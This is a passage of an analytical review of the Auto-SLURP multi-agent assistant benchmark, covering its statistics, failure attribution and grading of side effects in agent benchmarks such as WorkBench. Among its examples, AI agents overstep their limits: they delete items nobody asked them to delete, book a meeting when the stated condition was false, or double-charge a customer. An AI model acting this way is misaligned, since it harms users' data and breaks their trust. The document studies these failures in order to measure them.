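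The price differences also seem to come more from this particular set-up than from the libraries. CamelAI cost almost four times as much as LangGraph with GPT-4 but the same with DeepSeek-V3. AIMultiple, a consultancy, found similarly small differences in a 2026 comparison of 12 frameworks on another task, where CAMEL (the same as CamelAI) cost $1.45 per thousand runs and LangGraph $1.50. Waiting for the model took up 98% to 99% of the time in its tests. A framework's cost therefore depends mostly on how often it calls the model and how much text it sends each time, and a developer can change both.

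The last column of the table gives AgentLite a count of one, which understates the range of models it can run. AgentLite officially supports only OpenAI's models, but it also ran DeepSeek-V3, probably because DeepSeek's service accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

### How much of the ranking is luck?

A different set of 100 requests would have given different scores. The typical size of this sampling error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of all such requests the framework would finish and n is the number tested. For AgentLite with GPT-4, which scored 46%, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 36% to 56%, and AutoGen's 44% is well inside it.

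This calculation doesn't account for both frameworks receiving the same requests. A sharper test is to compare them only on the requests that one finished and the other didn't. With GPT-4, AgentLite finished two more requests than AutoGen. At best for AgentLite, the two frameworks differed only on those two requests. But if the frameworks were equally good, one of them would win both requests half the time, so even this result is no evidence that AgentLite is better.

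Some of the larger gaps are more reliable. AgentLite's 25-point lead over CamelAI with GPT-4 is almost four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Its 14-point lead over LangGraph is about twice the standard error, so it is likely, but not certain, to be real.

The rerun with 1,000 requests is the best evidence in the paper because it reduces the standard error of each score to about 1.5 points. Shen and Shen conclude that it preserved the ranking "AgentLite >AutoGen, CamelAI >LangGraph". That is true only if AutoGen and CamelAI are counted as tied for second, because CamelAI beat AutoGen by 39% to 36% on the smaller set but lost to it by 42.0% to 36.4% on the larger one.

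CamelAI's original lead of three requests was most likely luck. AutoGen's lead in the rerun was 56 requests, more than two and a half standard errors, and is probably real. The larger test therefore distinguished the two frameworks, and the paper could have reported that AutoGen beat CamelAI with DeepSeek-V3, which is a clearer result than the one it claims.

AgentLite's lead over AutoGen in the rerun was smaller, at 39 requests, or about four in a hundred. Whether luck could explain it depends on how many requests only one of the two finished. If that number is d, the standard error of the lead is about √d, so the lead is more than two standard errors as long as d is below about 380. For two unrelated systems with these scores, d would be about 490. But these two used the same model and similar instructions, so they probably failed on many of the same requests, which would lower d. The lead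 is therefore probably real, but Shen and Shen report only the totals, so readers cannot check d.

The rerun used only DeepSeek-V3, so it can't confirm the order for GPT-4, where CamelAI came last instead of LangGraph. Cost may be why GPT-4 was left out, since 1,000 requests through AutoGen would have cost about $800 with GPT-4 and less than $20 with DeepSeek-V3. The extra requests also came from SLURP, so a consistent result shows only how the frameworks handle more requests of the same kind, which is weak support for the paper's claim that its conclusions generalise.

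To check the grading, Shen and Shen picked 25 samples at random from the DeepSeek-V3 results and compared the automatic scores with human judgements across the four frameworks. The two agreed 95% of the time. Since 95% of 25 isn't a whole number, the check presumably covered 25 requests in each framework, with agreement on 95 of the 100 runs.

That is good agreement, since a grader that passed runs at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed with people only about half the time. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain why every framework failed most requests. The check is less helpful for close comparisons, because the paper doesn't report whether the automatic grader was too strict or too lenient in the other five cases, or which frameworks they came from. If all five were failures that the grader had passed for one framework, that framework's score on the 25 requests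 would be 20 points too high. There is no reason to assume this happened, but a check of this size can't rule out a bias of a few points, and AgentLite leads AutoGen by only a few points in two of the three runs.

### Bugs and prompts

Suppose that the gaps are real. It still isn't obvious that they measure the quality of the frameworks.

CamelAI scored 18 points higher with DeepSeek-V3 than with GPT-4, but the gap may have little to do with which model is better at carrying out the tasks. Shen and Shen attribute its 21% score with GPT-4 to trouble choosing the right tool, "largely due to bugs in its interface with GPT-4". They apparently left those bugs in place for the test, though they did fix some problems in how CamelAI read DeepSeek-V3's responses, because that model wouldn't run otherwise.

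Counting bugs against a framework is reasonable when advising a developer who has to choose one that week. But a bug is weak evidence of whether agents work well together by playing roles, and the next release could fix it.

Shen and Shen attribute LangGraph's problem to how it assembled the text for each agent. It joined the current agent's instructions and all the agents' results into one list without adjusting them. AutoGen kept the manager's instructions separate from the specialists' and gave the manager a description of what each specialist did.

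In the prompts printed in the paper, LangGraph's manager gets the names of the agents and a paragraph about the order in which to use them. AutoGen's manager gets that order too, but its prompt also includes the location agent's job, which is to format a location, and the current location, New York. After the conversation so far, AutoGen's prompt repeats the instruction to choose the next role and return only its name. A manager with LangGraph's prompt could more easily send a question about traffic to the location agent.

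AgentLite adds what Shen and Shen call "think and react". The agent writes down its reasoning before it acts, then reads the result and reasons again. An agent that reads "time format not right" would then have a chance to correct the time.

These explanations are plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests them. A simple test would be to give LangGraph's manager the same descriptions as AutoGen's, or to add the reasoning step to AutoGen, and check whether the scores rise. The failure counts only partly support the explanation for AutoGen's advantage. With GPT-4, the manager was at fault in a much smaller share of failures in AutoGen than in LangGraph, but with DeepSeek-V3 the share was larger in AutoGen.

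If the explanations are right, the test compared four particular prompts, two of which gave the manager better instructions. The scores would then be weaker evidence about the libraries themselves. LangGraph's 32%, for example, would be the score of one assistant built with LangGraph, and a developer can rewrite that assistant's manager prompt in a few minutes and keep everything else.

Shen and Shen tried to keep the comparison fair by using the same roles, tools and descriptions of each agent's job. But the LangGraph version has an extra agent for writing the reply that isn't in the AutoGen version's list of roles. AutoGen's manager can also hand the turn to a computer terminal or to itself, so it has more ways to choose wrongly. Since Shen and Shen adjusted the prompts while setting up the assistants, some frameworks may also have ended up with better-tuned prompts than others.

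Shen and Shen also tried AgentVerse, AutoAgents and OpenAI Agents, but found that these either had no general way of deciding which agent should act next or came with too little information to build the assistant. The ranking therefore covers only the four frameworks they could test, though many more existed at the time.

### Short requests, simulated servers

Most of the 100 requests are simple, and many resemble "play kari jobe for me". Nine have no slots, 55 have one, 33 have two, two have three and one has four, for an average of 1.3. Shen and Shen take this as a sign that the tasks are "sufficiently complex", but it seems to suggest the opposite, since almost two-thirds of the requests have at most one slot.

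Slot counts are an imperfect guide to difficulty, because a request with one slot may still need a date, a place and the right server, as the sunscreen question did. But if the best framework fails more than half of such short requests, it's unlikely that they were too hard to plan. More often, the framework fails to get a label, a time format or a handoff exactly right. A real assistant has to get these details right too, but that is a narrower skill than carrying out the "complex, multi-step operations" that the benchmark is meant to test.

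The simulated servers make the test repeatable and safe. Nobody receives a stray email, and a tester doesn't need 23 kinds of account. But the servers also leave out some of the work. None of the five specialists has the job of finding John's email address, for example, so an assistant can pass the email request without looking in an address book. It also doesn't have to find out where the user is, because the instructions place everyone in New York.

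Some of AutoGen's failures might also have been successes with a less strict service. The simulated traffic service rejected "right now" because of its format, whereas a real one would probably default to the current time when a user gives none. Shen and Shen acknowledge that results with their servers may differ from results in live use, but they don't estimate by how much or in which direction.

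The outside services return news, weather and search results that change from day to day, so two runs of the same request may receive different data. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't prevent this, and it doesn't make a hosted model perfectly repeatable either. The paper gives one score for each combination of framework and model and reports no repeated runs, so it doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs.

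### What has happened since

The scores come from two models that are now old, running in early versions of four frameworks. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, more than two years before the EMNLP version appeared. For about a year it led the index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scores 129, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 161. DeepSeek has also released newer models, including V3.2 in December 2025 and V4-Pro in April 2026.

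A current model would very probably finish far more than 47% of these requests, since most are a sentence long and need one or two details in the right format. We can't tell from the old scores how many more. Even a model that corrected all its own mistakes would still have to match the simulated servers' fixed formats, and it could be marked wrong because of any errors in the answer key.

The frameworks have changed almost as much. VentureBeat quotes Microsoft as saying that AutoGen will still get bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features. Microsoft introduced its replacement, Agent Framework, in October 2025 and released version 1.0 in 2026. Agent Framework combines AutoGen's ways of coordinating agents with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for businesses. A separate community project, AG2, continues the AutoGen line.

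Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, survey the software available by August 2026. They list LangGraph and CAMEL among the systems for coordinating several agents, and include AutoGen because of its historical influence. Their table doesn't include AgentLite, which came first in all of Auto-SLURP's runs. The table is a selection, so this doesn't prove that people have stopped using AgentLite, but it didn't become one of the standard tools.

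The frameworks that remain have features that the 2025 test didn't examine. LangGraph can save its progress, pause for a person's approval and resume later, according to Feng and colleagues. CAMEL can divide a task among workers according to their abilities and run them in parallel, though neither framework's features would help much with a request to play a song.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Auto-SLURP with newer models or frameworks. A rerun wouldn't be especially hard, because Shen and Shen have shared the data under a permissive licence, along with a LangGraph example and grading scripts. But few people seem to have taken the benchmark up. As of July 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed one linked dataset and no linked models or demonstration apps. The benchmark is also missing from Feng and colleagues' long table of agent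 tests.

A newer benchmark, MAFBench (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026), tests several frameworks, including LangGraph and AutoGen, under controlled conditions. But it uses different tasks, so its results can't show whether LangGraph would still finish only a quarter to a third of SLURP's requests.

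## Where do requests fail, and does better understanding fix them?

Even the best of Auto-SLURP's four frameworks failed more than half of the requests. When Shen and Shen traced the failures to individual agents, they most often found the fault in the intent agent, which labels each request with an intent and slots. They then trained a small model to do that job, and the share of requests that AutoGen finished rose from 40% to 62%. Better understanding may explain only part of this gain, because many of the intent agent's errors were in how it wrote the label, and an agent can understand a request and still write the label wrong.

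### How Auto-SLURP assigns blame

Shen and Shen look for a culprit only once a whole run has failed. They use these rules:

| Part | Blamed if |
|---|---|
| Intent agent | It makes a wrong prediction that leads to the failure |
| Time agent | It supplies a wrong time that harms the outcome |
| Location agent | It supplies a wrong location that harms the outcome |
| URL agent | It picks the wrong address or parameters, or fails to fix a wrong intent that it could have corrected |
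| Request agent | It gets the right data but gives the user a wrong reply |
| Manager | It calls the wrong agent next |
| Function call | The call itself is incorrect |

A mistake counts only if no later agent repairs it, and it can then count against two agents. Suppose the intent agent labels "play kari jobe for me" as a question about music, and the URL agent, which could have corrected the label, sends the request to the question-answering server. Both agents get the blame, so the agents' shares of the blame for one framework can add up to more than 100%, as they do for AutoGen with GPT-4 (133%).

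| Framework and model | Failed runs | Intent | Manager | URL | Time | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamelAI, GPT-4 | 79 | 54% | 9% | 14% | 18% | Function call 18% |
| CamelAI, DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 50.8% | 49.2% | 4.9% | 8.2% | Function call 1.6% |
| LangGraph, GPT-4 | 68 | 34% | 53% | 13% | 12% | |
| LangGraph, DeepSeek-V3 | 68 | 39.7% | 36.8% | 7.4% | 29.6% | Location 1.5%, request 1.5% |
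| AutoGen, GPT-4 | 56 | 68% | 13% | 43% | 9% | |
| AutoGen, DeepSeek-V3 | 64 | 43.8% | 46.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% | Request 1.6% |
| AgentLite, GPT-4 | 54 | 69% | 0% | 19% | 19% | Location 7% |
| AgentLite, DeepSeek-V3 | 53 | 69.8% | 3.8% | 45.3% | 7.5% | Request 5.7% |

The intent agent has the largest share in six of the eight rows. The manager's share is larger for LangGraph with GPT-4 (53% against 34%) and for AutoGen with DeepSeek-V3 (46.9% against 43.8%).

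Some of these leads are very small. With DeepSeek-V3, the intent agent was at fault in 31 of CamelAI's failures and the manager in 30. The counts were 27 and 25 in LangGraph, and 28 and 30 in AutoGen. Shen and Shen's claim that the intent agent is the main source of failure holds for AgentLite and for most of the GPT-4 runs. In the other three DeepSeek-V3 assistants, choosing the wrong next agent led to about as many failures as mislabeling the request.

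The shares are also a poor way to compare frameworks, because the total number of failures differs. With GPT-4, the intent agent caused 69% of failures in AgentLite and 54% in CamelAI, but it caused fewer failures in AgentLite (37) than in CamelAI (43). Its share is higher in AgentLite mainly because the manager there was almost never at fault.

Changing the model changed how often each agent was involved in failures. When Shen and Shen switched AutoGen from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, failures involving the intent agent fell from 38 to 28, while those involving the manager rose from 7 to 30. CamelAI changed similarly. The biggest problem for a developer to fix under one model might therefore not be the biggest under the next.

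These figures all depend on someone applying the rules correctly. Shen and Shen's comparison with human judgement covered only whether a run passed or failed. They don't report who assigned the blame, or whether a second person would have assigned it the same way.

### Who spoiled the traffic question?

The question "what is the traffic like right now" shows how much judgement the rules require. AutoGen's run failed because no agent converted "right now" into a time that the server accepts. The time agent is at fault if the manager called it and it passed the phrase along unchanged, but the manager is at fault if it skipped the time agent. The URL agent could share the blame in either case, because it is responsible for wrong parameters. The log printed in the paper begins at the server call, so a reader can't tell which happened.

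In LangGraph's run, the location agent tried to answer the question itself. The manager seems to be at fault, since it was instructed to call the location agent only when the label contained a place, though the call was understandable because a traffic report does need a place. The location agent also overstepped its role, but under the rules it is at fault only for a wrong location, and it correctly named New York.

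The AutoGen run failed with the correct intent, so better understanding of the request would not have prevented the failure. The run needed a converted time, or an agent that read the server's error message and tried again.

### Training the intent agent

To test whether the intent agent was limiting the assistant's performance, Shen and Shen fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta lets anyone download, on Auto-SLURP's training requests. They used it as AutoGen's intent agent and kept GPT-4 for all the other agents. The assistant finished 40% of the 100 test requests with the original Llama model in that role and 62% with the fine-tuned one. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 22-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

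AutoGen scored 44% with GPT-4 in every role, including the intent agent's. Replacing a small untrained model with the far stronger GPT-4 therefore added only about four completed requests, while training the small model added 22. If most failures came from misunderstanding ordinary sentences, GPT-4 should have helped much more. The training requests probably gave the small model information that GPT-4 had no access to, such as the exact labels that Auto-SLURP's servers require.

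Shen and Shen also scored the intent agent by itself, in the 15 domains with at least three test requests. Their strict score requires the right intent and slots in the right form. Their relaxed score ignores errors in the names of slots. The last row below combines all 15 domains, weighted by approximate size:

| Domain | Original, strict | Original, relaxed | Fine-tuned, strict | Fine-tuned, relaxed |
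|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Household devices | 33.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Calendar | 11.8% | 29.4% | 76.5% | 82.4% |
| Weather | 0% | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Music | 0% | 10.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| General questions | 0% | 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Podcasts | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| All 15 domains | about 11% | about 29% | about 76% | about 78% |

The assistant finished 40% of all requests, even though the original model scored 0% on the strict measure in ten of the 15 domains. The model produced about ten fully correct labels across those 15 domains. Even if it also labeled every request in the few remaining, smaller domains correctly, at least 24 of the 40 finished requests must have started from a faulty label. Later agents, such as the URL agent, inferred the intended meaning.

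The relationship reversed after training, when the intent agent got about 71 labels entirely right but the assistant finished only 62 requests. At least nine requests therefore failed despite perfect labels. Further work on the intent agent can't fix those failures, though it could still help with others, particularly podcast requests.

### Misunderstood or mislabeled?

Among the faults Shen and Shen count as "intent errors", only choosing the wrong kind of action is clearly a failure to understand. The category also includes cases where the agent chooses the right action but gives a slot the wrong name, or describes the request in prose when the next agent needs a structured label.

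Email best shows the difference between using the wrong slot name and misunderstanding a request. The original model got none of the seven email labels right on the strict measure, but four were correct when slot names were ignored. An agent that writes SLURP's original "person: john" where Auto-SLURP requires "to_person: john" hasn't misunderstood the request.

Ignoring slot names removes about 17 of the original model's roughly 84 errors across the 15 domains, or a fifth. Format causes at least that share of the errors, because the relaxed score still penalizes labels written as prose. The true share is probably much higher, since GPT-4 helped little and later agents could still use many of the faulty labels.

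Some errors do seem to be about meaning. Llama got only one in ten music labels right even on the relaxed measure, and it may have confused playing music with asking about it, as many of Ganesh and colleagues' small models did. But even this is partly a matter of convention, because a model can't always guess where a benchmark draws the line between two intents, though it can learn this from training.

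A developer might get some of the 22 points without training, either by listing every permitted slot name in the intent agent's instructions or by having the harness reject a label with an unknown name and ask the agent to rewrite it. Shen and Shen didn't try either, so their experiment shows that better labels lead to more finished tasks, but not how much of the improvement came from better understanding.

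Strict formats cause trouble in other multi-agent systems too. *MASLab* (2025) examines AgentVerse running on a 14-billion-parameter model. On a set of maths problems, 57% of its failures were format errors that left it without a final answer, and the other 43% were wrong answers. Some of the format errors occurred when the model recruited its team, a step where it has to list a set number of agents in a set format.

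Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but a different problem dominates on longer tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) includes 400 failed runs from τ²-Bench, a test built around customer-service conversations, and marks the critical error in each. About 61% of those errors arose while the agent was reasoning, mostly because it misread information from earlier in the run. Better understanding would help there, but the agent needs to understand the whole history, not just the opening request.

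### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a catalogue of 14 types of failure. It is based on six experts' study of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. The failures fall into three groups: problems with the system's design, such as an agent ignoring its role or repeating a step; breakdowns between agents, such as one withholding information another needs; and failures to check the work properly before finishing.

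The experts refined the definitions until they agreed well on how to apply them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A language model's labels, based on the same definitions, matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.77, which made it practical to label a much larger collection of 1,642 runs.

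LangGraph's traffic run would be easier to classify with MAST than with Auto-SLURP's rules, because the location agent plainly ignored its role. MAST would also count a missing check as a fault, which Auto-SLURP's rules can't do. None of the five specialists is assigned to check the final reply, so no particular agent was responsible for noticing when AutoGen's assistant got back "time format not right". That is a fault in the design, and replacing the intent agent wouldn't fix it.

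Cemri and colleagues tried design changes of this sort, and two of the changes raised success rates by 9.4% and 15.6%. These gains are modest and leave many failures, but they support the view that developers can improve an assistant without a better model.

MAST covers failures among agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace, as Auto-SLURP's do. Personal assistants will increasingly have to deal with assistants that belong to other people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failure types for agents with different users and private information. Some of MAST's types, including the loss of a shared conversation history, no longer apply, and others change meaning. An agent that withholds information from a teammate is usually making a mistake, but an assistant is right to withhold its user's medical appointments from a stranger's assistant.

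### Finding the step that went wrong

MAST labels a whole run, but a developer reading a thirty-step log also needs to know where the failure began. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that in systems with many handoffs, one wrong fact or misdirected message can spread from agent to agent until its origin is hard to see. Automated failure attribution uses a language model to read the log and identify the agent and step responsible.

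*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task of identifying the agent and step that caused a failure, along with Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers tested language models in three ways: giving them the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, or repeatedly halving it to narrow down the error. At best, the models identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

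The models did better when their verdicts were added up over many failures than on single cases. That is mildly reassuring about tables of each agent's share of failures, like Auto-SLURP's, because random mistakes in assigning blame should partly cancel out. But a systematic mistake, such as a rule that blames the URL agent for other agents' errors, will raise that agent's share however many runs there are.

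Part of the difficulty was that Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received, much like the AutoGen log that starts at the server call. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of those failures from the logs alone. Their own collection, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with each agent's full inputs and outputs. Using these full records, a model that could browse the log found the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Letting it rerun the system from suspicious points raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, step accuracy fell to 17%.

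Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems Chen and colleagues tested. The model located 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. An early planning mistake may look harmless until something else fails. An intent agent always acts near the start, so its errors may be easy to miss in long runs. Auto-SLURP's runs are short, however, and its labels are easy to check.

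The two collections also differ on which agent is at fault. An intent agent might mislabel an email request, and a second agent whose job includes correcting bad labels might then miss the error. Zhang and colleagues would blame the intent agent, because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the second agent, because the run could still have succeeded until that agent missed the error. If the second agent were Auto-SLURP's URL agent, Shen and Shen would blame both. Each answer is reasonable, but a developer would change different parts of the assistant depending on which one they followed.

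### Do people agree on the culprit?

Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well before they discussed the cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for any number of annotators, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement. Three experts read 289 logs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The researchers conclude that many failures have no single root cause. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might think it was fine to start by writing code.

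They are probably right that some failures have several defensible explanations, but the instructions explain part of the gap in agreement. Their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, using their own idea of how the task should have gone, so a more thorough expert would produce more disagreement. Chen and colleagues asked for one step and gave a definition. People agree more when the question is narrower, but that doesn't make their answers more useful for repairs.

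In and colleagues also argue that language models are better at attribution than earlier tests suggested. They had each model rank the suspicious steps and compared its ranking with the experts' combined one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer, hand-built systems, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. The measure gives partial credit, so a model can do much better than chance on it and still score low at naming the one exact step.

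Researchers can identify the cause of a failure without relying on human opinion by planting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run up to a chosen step and injects a mistake there. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the runs that then fail. The benchmark contains 12,326 such failures.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, tested the same methods on both real and planted errors. DeFA itself maps how each step uses the results of earlier ones, then traces a failure back through the map. The best results so far look like this:

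| Collection | Failures | How the culprit is known | Best accuracy, agent | Best accuracy, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, in 2025 | 184 | Human annotators | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, with DeFA | 184 | Human annotators | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Human annotators with full inputs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, with DeFA | 300 (89 for the agent) | Planted error | 85.4% | 80.3% |

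The progress on Who&When since 2025 comes largely from better methods. When Deng and colleagues gave three 2026 models the whole log at once, the models found the exact step in only 15% to 18% of cases. With the same method, they got 68% to 72% right on the planted errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot because the run was sound until that point. Human labels may also be wrong or arguable more often than labels for planted errors. A score of 80% on planted errors therefore doesn't mean that a tool would find 80% of the faults in an assistant like AutoGen's, where one failed run often had several.

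Language models can be unreliable judges of why a system failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that judges given the same final answer and the same correct answer could still disagree about the cause of a failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares judges on 57 runs, ten of which had succeeded. Three judges from different model families marked the same step in only three of the 57 runs. The GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. Two human annotators agreed exactly on 15 of 30 failures and flagged almost none of the successful runs, but they also often decided that a failed run contained no clear mistake.

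### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

A developer can avoid some of this disagreement by changing the suspected part and running the assistant again. Shen and Shen did this in their fine-tuning experiment, which makes it more convincing than their table attributing failures to parts of the assistant. Changing the intent agent led to 22 more finished requests, whatever an annotator might think about individual runs.

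Automatic diagnoses have passed similar tests. *AgenTracer* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Who&When's, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find errors. Feeding the model's diagnoses back to existing multi-agent systems improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a program that turns past runs into written advice for an agent, and accuracy on new tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. Trace2Skill already learned from those runs in its own way, so the gain came from better diagnosis, not just from having feedback.

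Shen and Shen did not run a matching experiment on the manager. With DeepSeek-V3, the manager was at fault in 30 of AutoGen's 64 failures, and the intent agent in 28. Rewriting the manager's instructions would take far less work than training a model.

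## How can a test check that the right action was taken, and no other?

Shen and Shen counted 22 more finished requests after training the intent agent. To count them, they needed a way to tell finished requests from failed ones. When a request calls for a change, a grader has to check that the assistant made the change the user wanted and no others. A grader that checks only for the wanted change will pass an assistant that books the right flight but also deletes the user's emails, though such a grader is easier to build.

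### One request, three runs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "move my meeting with Ann to Friday". The calendar holds a half-hour meeting with Ann on Wednesday at 2 p.m. and a budget review on Friday at 10 a.m. The user expects Ann's meeting to keep its time of day and its length. Here are three ways the assistant might respond, after searching the calendar for Ann:

| Run | What the assistant does | Calendar afterwards |
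|---|---|---|
| Direct | Changes the start of Ann's meeting to Friday at 2 p.m. | Both meetings, with Ann's on Friday |
| Other route | Creates a new meeting with Ann on Friday at 2 p.m., then deletes the old one | The same, except that Ann's meeting has a new ID number |
| Extra deletion | Changes the start of Ann's meeting, then deletes the budget review | Ann's meeting only |

A good grader should pass the first two runs and fail the third.

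### Matching the calls

The simplest method is to write down the correct tool calls in advance and compare them with the assistant's calls. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use, matches tool names and parameters this way. *PAUSE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such matching often rejects wording that differs but has the same meaning.

For the meeting with Ann, the answer key would list a search and an update. An exact comparison correctly passes the direct run and fails the run with the extra deletion, but it also fails the run that took the other route and left the calendar just as the user wanted. A looser comparison, which requires only that the expected calls appear somewhere in the run, still fails that run. It also passes the run with the extra deletion, because that run includes both the search and the update.

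Under call matching, an assistant can also lose marks for recovering from a mistake. Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *WorkBench*, describe an agent that tries to add a task to the "Front End" board, gets an error giving the board's name as "Front end", and repeats the call with the right name. The user gets the right result, but the first call isn't in the answer key. Guo, Xu and colleagues, in *MCP-AgentBench*, argue more generally that scoring each call against a fixed format underestimates how well agents finish whole tasks.

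Still, call matching doesn't need a working calendar, and it shows a developer which argument was wrong. It can also grade requests that don't change any data. If an assistant looks up the UV index for the wrong afternoon, the mistake appears in the call but not in any database.

### Comparing the final state

WorkBench checks the results of an agent's tool calls, not the calls themselves. Its agents work in a simulated office with 26 tools and five databases: a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board. Styles and colleagues generated its 690 tasks from 69 templates, and some tasks need as many as 12 actions. For each task, a program computes what all five databases should contain at the end. The agent passes if their actual contents match, whatever actions it took to get there.

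This method fails the run with the extra deletion because the budget review is missing. It also fails the run that took the other route if ID numbers have to match. A tester can leave ID numbers out of the comparison, but then has to decide what else to leave out. In a real calendar, for example, Ann might receive a cancellation and a new invitation instead of a single notice of the change. Some users wouldn't care, but others would have to explain to Ann that they weren't cancelling on her.

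Comparing the whole state can catch errors that checking only the goal would miss. A grader that checks only whether the calendar has a meeting with Ann on Friday at 2 p.m. would pass all three runs.

The best agent in 2024, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of WorkBench's tasks. Styles and colleagues also counted side effects, which are runs that changed the databases in a way that didn't match the answer key, such as by emailing the wrong person. Failing without changing anything doesn't count as a side effect. GPT-4 had side effects on 26% of tasks.

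Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, tested 24 models on a corrected version of WorkBench. The best, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of tasks and had side effects on 1.9%. Broadly, the models that finished the most tasks also did the least unintended damage, as Styles and Miller conclude. But Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks and had side effects on about 13, so in roughly four in five of its failures it changed something it shouldn't have, compared with a little under half for GPT-4 in 2024. These figures contradict Styles and Miller's claim that the strongest agents "now fail almost entirely in harmless ways".

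Strong agents now fail much less often, but when they do, it is usually because they have acted on a wrong conclusion. In one WorkBench task, the user asks the agent to book a meeting with a colleague, Dmitri, if he has any overdue tasks. Dmitri has two tasks due that day and none overdue, but a model booked the meeting anyway.

The 97.7% is probably a little too high. WorkBench's tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them, and Styles and Miller note that a real inbox is much messier than the simulated one.

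### Required changes and allowed changes

It helps to write down what a state check should test. Let s₀ be the state before the run, s₁ the state after it, and D(s₀, s₁) the set of differences between them. Let R be the set of changes that the request requires, and A the set of changes that it allows, which includes everything in R. Then:

Success = 1 if R ⊆ D(s₀, s₁) ⊆ A, and 0 otherwise.

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The left half of the condition is true if every required change happened, and the right half is true if no changes happened outside the allowed set.

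For the meeting with Ann, R contains two changes: the Wednesday meeting disappears, and a half-hour meeting with Ann appears on Friday at 2 p.m. A also contains harmless changes, such as a new ID number and a notice to Ann. The direct run and the other route both meet the condition. The run with the extra deletion fails because A doesn't include deleting the budget review.

Some requests have several good outcomes. If the user had said "any time on Friday afternoon", the tester could write an R and an A for each acceptable slot, and pass a run that satisfies any of the pairs. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines success as reaching one of a set of acceptable final states while preserving the existing data that matters. WorkBench avoids the problem by wording each task so that only one outcome is right. This makes grading simple but excludes many ordinary requests.

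A tester can easily forget to check that the assistant took no other action. The checklist for state comparisons in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes checking parts of the state unrelated to the task as well as those related to it. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark by Trivedi and colleagues, has programmatic tests for such unintended changes, according to *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026).

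Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark tests agents on customer service and other business tasks. In one example, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply was fine, and the expected calls appeared in the right order. Only the state check failed, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Each task lists the checks that apply to it, and a run succeeds only if it passes all of them.

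A final state can also look right after a harmful run. Suppose the assistant deletes the budget review, notices the mistake and creates the review again with the same details. The calendar is correct, but everyone invited may have received a cancellation. A test can catch this by counting sent messages as part of the state, or by checking the actions as well as the state. Banerjee and colleagues fail any run in which the agent attempts a forbidden action, even if the tool blocks it.

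Avoiding forbidden actions is easier than taking the right ones. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the 16 systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but passed every check in only 66.8%. In about a quarter of trials, the agent did nothing forbidden but still failed the task.

### Milestones along the way

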